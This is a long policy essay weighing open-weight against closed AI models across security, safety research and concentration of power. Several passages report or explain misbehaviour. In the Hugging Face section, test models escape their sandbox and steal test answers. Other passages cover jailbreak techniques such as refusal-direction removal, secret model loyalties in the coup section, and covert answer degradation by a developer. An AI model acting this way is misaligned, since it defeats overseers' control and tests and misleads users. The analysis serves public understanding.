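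The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. Senior officials debated sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After protests from technology companies, the administration shelved these measures and turned to making American models more competitive.

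Both sides had money at stake. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese competitors, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that such rules would protect the two companies' position. Former Commerce official Christopher Padilla called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". (*The New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.) Nearly 200 start-ups also objected, because cheap models keep their costs down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed a blanket ban and asked for controls based on what a model can do, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

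A ban on hosting would have reduced American companies' use of Chinese models much more than it would have reduced crime, because a hacker abroad could still have downloaded the weights or rented them from a host outside the United States. Sanctions might do more if they left Chinese developers with less money and fewer chips for the next model, but they would not affect weights already in circulation.

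The administration's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review before release, and that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Official testing before release would be most useful for open models, since their developers cannot take them back, but Chinese companies would have little reason to volunteer. AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights came out, but they had no power to delay the release.

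A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### The House chairs' report

On November 20 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, in which they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee's report compares these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks bought despite an official warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace than the equipment was, because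 anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, requiring companies to list the AI models inside their products, and testing Chinese models systematically.

These measures address risks to the people and companies that use Chinese models. A power company that knew which model its software contained could replace one that is easily hijacked by hidden instructions. The chairs also cite GLM-5.3's hacking ability and the South Korean attacks as warnings, but the measures would not protect the company from a criminal with a private copy of that model.

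The chairs also want the United States to build its own open-weight models, so that companies have a good alternative to Chinese ones. That would reduce American dependence on China, but hackers could just as easily download an American model and strip out its safeguards. If public money paid for the model, the government would have to decide at what level of hacking ability to stop publishing the weights.

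## Whether wide access helps defenders and safety research

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so supporters of open weights argue that spreading capability also spreads protection. But defenders have more work to do. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw in one target. To prevent the attack, someone has to find the flaw, write a fix and install it on the target's machines in time.

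### Finding, fixing and installing

Software companies have some advantages over attackers. They have their own source code and can test it as much as they like, and one fix can protect every customer. If AI sped up all three steps equally, a well-run company would probably gain more than the criminals attacking its products.

So far AI has mostly sped up finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that progress in security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, report and fix them.

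Installing a patch can take even longer. Healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch software, according to Jen Roberts of ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, she describes regional hospital chains and similar institutions as "target rich, but cyber poor". A small hospital may have nobody to test an update, or may be unable to switch off a machine that patients need, and a model that finds more flaws solves neither problem.

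A fix can make slow organisations easier to attack, because it draws attention to the flaw. By convention, researchers publish the details about 45 days after a patch comes out. A hospital that installs the patch after 491 days would spend about 446 of them running software with a publicly known flaw.

AI can help such organisations in other ways. One bank used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic also recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and keeping detailed logs, which give some protection even when a patch is late.

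### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

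Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the restricted test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and took them from its database.

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own servers. By their account, the work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company's systems.

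In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls this incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. The incident does show that a closed service can fail a defender during an emergency, and that a model several months behind the best ones at hacking can be good enough for reading logs.

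But GLM-5.2 helped only after the break-in, and Hugging Face had chips and AI specialists that a regional hospital would lack. Nobody has reported giving the same logs to a closed model with its safeguards relaxed, so open weights may not have been the only solution. Anthropic already had a programme that lifted some safeguards for approved security professionals, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar one after the breach. If Hugging Face had been approved beforehand, it might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send sensitive logs to an outside company.

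Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In a piece for the security-training organisation SANS, a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach warns that an AI reconstruction of an attack may be partly invented, and that rebuilding the affected machines from clean copies is better than relying on the reconstruction.

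### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a competition to build AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The prize pot was $30.5 million, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the August 2025 final.

The finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, at a cost of about $152 per task.

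Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom competed in the challenge or helped to run it, examined in *SoK* how much of this success came from AI. They tried fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing alone could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The competitors' systems found 22 that it missed, probably mostly because of the language models.

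The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Engineers who later checked the findings reproduced 27, but Woeste, whose organisation coordinated those checks, says some of these were not security problems by the affected projects' own standards.

Patches were harder to get right. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports on a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, in which 20 to 40 percent were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. Some wrong patches hide a crash without fixing its cause. Zhang and colleagues describe one that stopped a crash in image-processing software but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A small organisation that installed AI-written patches without expert review could break its software or wrongly believe it was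 safe.

All seven teams released their systems as open source so the public could reuse the tools it had paid for, but many relied on the competition's own computing setup and were hard to run elsewhere. A later project, OSS-CRS, gives them a common framework that works on ordinary machines. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of the flaws.

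An open tool can still depend on a closed model. Commercial models were more predictable and cheaper to work with, so only one finalist used an open model it had fine-tuned. A volunteer who downloads one of the free tools may therefore have to pay an AI company to run it. Today's open-weight models are probably better than the closed ones the finalists had in 2025, so they could lower that cost, but someone would have to adapt the tools and test them again.

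### Who received Mythos Preview

Staged access gives selected defenders a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic tried this on April 7, 2026, with Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*. More than 40 other organisations received it.

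After about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Outsiders can't see most of the partners' own fixes, but Anthropic publishes counts for open-source software, which it scans itself. The table shows the figures Anthropic (2026) gave on November 2 for Mythos Preview and its other models.

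| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some not reviewed | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, so that share should rise. But the reports also create work for maintainers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of the reports without an outside review, often at the maintainers' request.

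Critics think the programme has achieved less than Anthropic suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026, in German) explains that this figure covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every fix maintainers have released. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor.

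VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws were of little use to criminals, or that the programme succeeded in getting them fixed before criminals learned of them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic publishes too little detail for outsiders to judge. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk.

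The first partners included few organisations in power, water or healthcare. Anthropic added about 150 partners in June, many in these industries. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. The roughly 200 partners are at most 0.1 percent of that number. Organisations left out still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, but this doesn't fix weaknesses in their own code or network setup.

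In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with the newer Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The scanner reaches more organisations with less risk of misuse, but it would not have helped Hugging Face read its attack logs.

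### How long the head start has to be

Staged access helps most if defenders can finish their work before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have a similar model within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can now download, matched part of Mythos Preview's hacking ability after five months.

Suppose the head start is 150 days and defenders report a flaw on day 30. The maintainer then takes 14 days to patch it, which was the average in May for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. For the table, also assume that attackers find the same flaw as soon as they have an equally capable model, and that healthcare's 491 days begin when a patch comes out.

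| User of the software | Days to install | Protected on day | Result with a 150-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with weekly updates | 7 | 51 | 99 days early |
| Firm with quarterly updates | 90 | 134 | 16 days early |
| Average healthcare organisation | 491 | 535 | 385 days late |

If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, all three users would have been exposed until they installed the patch. The head start protects the two firms completely but leaves the healthcare organisation exposed for more than a year. Doubling the head start to 300 days would leave it exposed for 235 days, but updating quarterly would protect it within the original 150 days.

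The firm that updates quarterly is only 16 days early if the report arrives on day 30. If a backlog delays the report to day 90, the firm is 44 days late. Giving more people a model that finds flaws could lengthen the backlog unless more people also check reports and write patches.

Companies have begun to pay for some of that work. The security firm Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's challenge, works with OpenAI to help maintainers sort findings and write fixes. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs found and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised another $35 million in Claude credits. Public grants could pay maintainers' salaries, which credits cannot, and could also pay for technicians to install updates at small hospitals, which would help whether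 the next powerful model is open or closed.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Researchers who study why models behave as they do need the weights, or help from the developer, to see or change the calculations that produce a model's answers. Anyone with an account can test the answers.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it read harmful and harmless requests. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of request gave them a pattern associated with refusal. When they removed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The study showed how fragile this kind of safety training is, but it also gave people a way to remove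 it that takes little computation.

Work on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that would make those models comply with harmful requests. Some of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though rarely on Claude. Outsiders had found this kind of attack without the companies' permission, and the companies could then work on defences against it.

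Fully open models, such as OLMo, are released with their training data and code. Researchers can therefore also look for the source of a behaviour in the data, or retrain a small version with one part of the data removed.

None of this shows that open models are safer overall. Methods that work on a small open model may fail on a much larger one, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, which are usually closed.

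### Public grants and restricted access

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million to fund research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. By February 2026, further contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, had raised the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced its first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries. Those projects were less than a year old in December 2026, so it is too early to judge the fund by its discoveries.

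The fund can pay for work that companies neglect, such as mathematical theory. Its backers also include Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, so it is not fully independent of the industry. A grant does not give researchers the right to examine a closed model's weights.

Opponents of open weights argue that developers could give trusted researchers access without publishing the weights. Such access is already enough for some studies. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They found this without seeing GPT-4o's weights, although they also used open models to check how general the effect was.

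Developers can also help outsiders run tests. Academics built ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped the academics run it on closed models. After the breach, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour and publish their findings. The prototype involved was never meant for release, so outsiders could only have studied it through restricted access.

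Restricted access therefore suits research on the newest and most dangerous models, as long as the weights stay on the developer's machines. Sending out copies risks a leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

The drawback is that the developer chooses who gets access, what they can examine and often what they can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October report. A researcher with downloaded weights doesn't need permission, and others can repeat the experiment years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Britain's AI Security Institute could reduce this drawback by asking the companies that back the Alignment Project for model access and a written right to publish, as well as money.

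## Dangers of keeping advanced AI in few hands

People object to a few companies controlling advanced AI for different reasons. Some fear that a small group could use it to take over a country. Others object to companies deciding who may use the best models, to how little outsiders can check those companies' claims, or to their power over customers and competitors. A takeover is still hypothetical, but there are at least some recent examples of the other problems.

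### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who seizes power needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to run ministries, and they can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. (Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published it.) They describe three routes:

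- A head of state or chief executive could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone who controls a model's training could give it a secret loyalty. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

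No known coup has worked this way, and nobody has shown that AI could run an army or a ministry. But AI already lets armed forces do some jobs with far fewer people. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, told The Cognitive Revolution that Project Maven, a US military AI programme, had cut missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20.

If each team member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing an illegal order or reporting it, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. With 20 people, it is about 2 percent. Real people influence one another, and a single refusal may not stop the plot, but a smaller team has fewer people who might refuse or report the order.

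Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups, and to train models to follow those rules no matter who gives the orders. Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, and strong security would make such loyalties harder to insert. They also want powerful capabilities shared among several institutions so that no single person controls them. These safeguards depend on one another, because a model that refuses illegal orders is little protection if the person giving the orders can also retrain it.

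The third route needs a large lead, and downloadable models are currently only months behind the best public ones. However, companies use some models themselves before anyone else can. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally, though that model was only slightly better than Mythos 5. Ball expects more of the important decisions to concern such internal use. Regulation that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover it. If AI research speeds up sharply inside one company, outsiders might not know how large its lead has become.

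### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude

Companies already control access to advanced AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used separate programs to detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, and Anthropic told users when this happened.

Anthropic treated work on frontier language models differently. If someone asked for help with, say, the software that trains such models or the design of AI chips, Fable would give a worse answer without the user knowing. Under the original policy, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, changing the model's internal activity as it worked, or slightly adjusting its weights.

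Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with Claude Fable 5, says the company did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the capability limits on Fable 5 would enforce that ban against people who ignored it. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). That small share could still include much of the work that might produce a competitor.

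After a day of protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with fewer mistakes (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic now called its decision to hide the limits "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction itself stayed, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

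Users learned of the policy only because Anthropic disclosed it, and they would have struggled to find it by testing. If the hidden limits cut Fable's success rate on some set of tasks from 80 to 60 percent, a tester would need to run about 80 tasks on the limited model and 80 on the unlimited one to have a good chance of noticing. Few outsiders could have obtained the unlimited model.

Visible limits also have drawbacks. On a test of programming and computer tasks, Fable triggered a safeguard in 21 percent of attempts and scored 84.3 percent. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for selected partners, scored 88 percent. According to Anthropic's early count, the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions in everyday use. The company also began storing all traffic to these models for 30 days to help detect misuse. A hospital that lets no patient data leave its network,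 like the one in Brussels, could not accept that condition.

Jeremy Howard of the non-profit research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while denying that help to everyone else. Fortune (2026) reports that he suggested the opposite rule, under which everyone except the company with the top model could use it to build better AI. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but it would more likely slow the leader until someone else overtook it. The rule would also require inspectors inside the leading company.

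Konwinski, whose research commons would compete for the same scientists, thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume the decision was its to make. Anthropic's safety reason may be sincere, but the policy also protected its business, so its motives are hard to separate. Outsiders could appeal only to the company.

### When the state controls access

Putting a government in charge might not help. On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Ball says officials imposed such controls with about 90 minutes' notice. Customers had to go back to a weaker model until Anthropic restored access.

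The Pentagon and Anthropic are in dispute over who may limit the state's use of a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Ball understood the label to apply only to Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. He noted that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had kept its contract and reportedly respected the company's limits.

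Courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

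The coup argument gives some support to both sides. An army that relies on a model should worry that the developer could secretly change it. But if the developer can set no limits, it cannot stop a leader from using the model against the public. Laws that bind both the developer and the leader would be safer than trusting either one, especially if courts could enforce them quickly.

Ball is more alarmed by secret testing. Under a voluntary federal programme, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Intelligence agencies would run most of the tests, and the details would be classified. He fears that officials will test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody may disclose. He thinks a small circle of officials will handle new capabilities worse than a whole society working on the problem at once.

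Ball was about to join a company that such a programme would test, so he had an interest in limiting it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a model's successful attacks could help criminals. But the government could still publish the models' names, the general standards and how many models failed.

He sees wide use of AI as a political check, since banks, universities and whole industries would resist a government that tried to take it over. They would have reason to object, but if they all rented the same few closed models, one order could still cut them off, as it did in June. Their dependence might also make them defend the AI companies against sensible regulation.

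### How much outsiders can check

In June 2026 Anthropic rated as very low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In August it raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in tests of hacking ability.

METR reviewed that judgement in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

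METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the published evidence did. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring. The rating also becomes less reassuring as models improve, because it depends on their limited ability.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the evidence and publish such a critical review. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment in early 2026, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. But all four companies had volunteered, and a company with more to hide could have declined.

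Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. The company said on October 9 that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

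Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

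Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they sent the letter to three of OpenAI's own oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Neither side has published the messages at issue, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Companies need to protect secrets, and auditors who could not be trusted with them would lose access. But even if the firings were justified, other employees may now tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce that effect by letting an independent investigator read the messages and publish a conclusion.

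### What a crash could do to competition

Concentration also gives companies power over prices and the businesses that build on their models. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that control of the underlying infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large firms build the next generation of AI applications.

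Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the American railways could make this worse by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. According to Fortune (2026), railway construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 and accounted for nearly 5 percent of GDP at its peak in the early 1870s.

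Anthropic's finances illustrate the danger. Even the lower estimate of its computing commitments, $441 billion, is more than three times its $131 billion in cash. If its income stopped growing and investors lost interest, it would have to renegotiate with suppliers such as Amazon and Google. Those companies have large profits from other businesses and might be able to buy Anthropic cheaply.

Regulators often measure the effect of such a purchase with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Among the five developers in Epoch AI's December 2025 estimates of compute in use, the index is about 2,200. If Google bought Anthropic, the index would rise to about 3,200. The 2023 US merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. This increase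 would be about ten times the 100-point threshold, although the five developers' compute is only a stand-in for a real market.

A crash could weaken this protection. American law may allow a harmful merger if the target would otherwise fail and has no better buyer. In a severe crash, the only buyers with enough money might be the companies regulators least want to grow.

Previous crashes left behind railways and cables that other people could use cheaply. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's CITP, argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time, though open-weight research might survive and remain useful. AI chips also go out of date much faster than railway track.

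In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges governments to prepare now to refuse bailouts. Refusing would avoid rewarding reckless investors, but it could also let Google or Amazon take over a smaller developer. The bailouts and these consequences are still forecasts.

Dependence on a few suppliers also means that many customers can fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a serious fault that stops service at all of them. If the hospitals are split equally among ten models, each with the same risk but independent faults, the average loss is still one hospital a year. Failures happen more often, about once in ten years, but each usually affects only ten hospitals, and a complete failure becomes almost impossible. Real models are less independent, because the same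 attack can work on several of them and they may run in the same data centres.

### Which remedies address which danger

The table compares four common proposals. Each entry assumes that the policy works about as well as its supporters could reasonably hope.

| Danger | Open weights | Public compute | Antitrust law | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Narrow a public lead, but not a secret one | Little help, and may strengthen the state | Preserves rival developers | Can look for secret loyalties |
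| Control of access | Strong help, some months behind the frontier | Helps people run open models | Limited help | Can reveal hidden limits |
| Weak scrutiny | Let anyone study released models | Gives researchers machines for tests | Little help | Strong help if companies cannot refuse |
| Market power | Lower model prices, but not dependence on chip owners | Some help, on a small scale | Strong help, especially with mergers | Little help |
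| Common failure | Help if users choose different models | Can provide a backup | Preserves alternatives | Can find shared faults early |

Open weights are the best protection against a company that degrades its model's answers or withdraws the model, but they offer little protection against a coup that relies on an unreleased model. They can also give more people the means to do harm, which is a reason to share the most dangerous capabilities only among a few accountable institutions, as Davidson and his colleagues suggest.

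Who controls public compute matters as much as how much of it there is. A network of universities with their own machines would make researchers less dependent on both companies and ministers, while a single national data centre under the president's control could make them more dependent.

Antitrust officials could block a dominant company's purchase of a struggling competitor or look for another buyer before a crash leaves them with no choice. They could do less about Anthropic's limits on Fable, since American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Preserving more frontier developers would also increase the danger if, as in the racing model, developers take more risks when they have more competitors.

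Audits are the only one of the four that can reach models still inside a company. Auditors looking for secret loyalties would need to be able to see training records and question staff without the company's consent, and those staff would need legal protection. The same rules should cover the government's systems, because otherwise the most powerful user of AI could go unexamined.

Public research grants could leave control of the frontier almost unchanged. The Decentralization Research Center found that most alternatives to concentrated AI fall outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems and do not need to match those systems. Such projects can still give a clinic or a small firm more choice. But a programme could double the number of researchers with computing time while the same companies kept deciding what their best models do, and for whom. Grants could also fund better tests,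 tools that make it easier to leave a supplier, and auditors, though the auditors would need legislation to get access to the companies.
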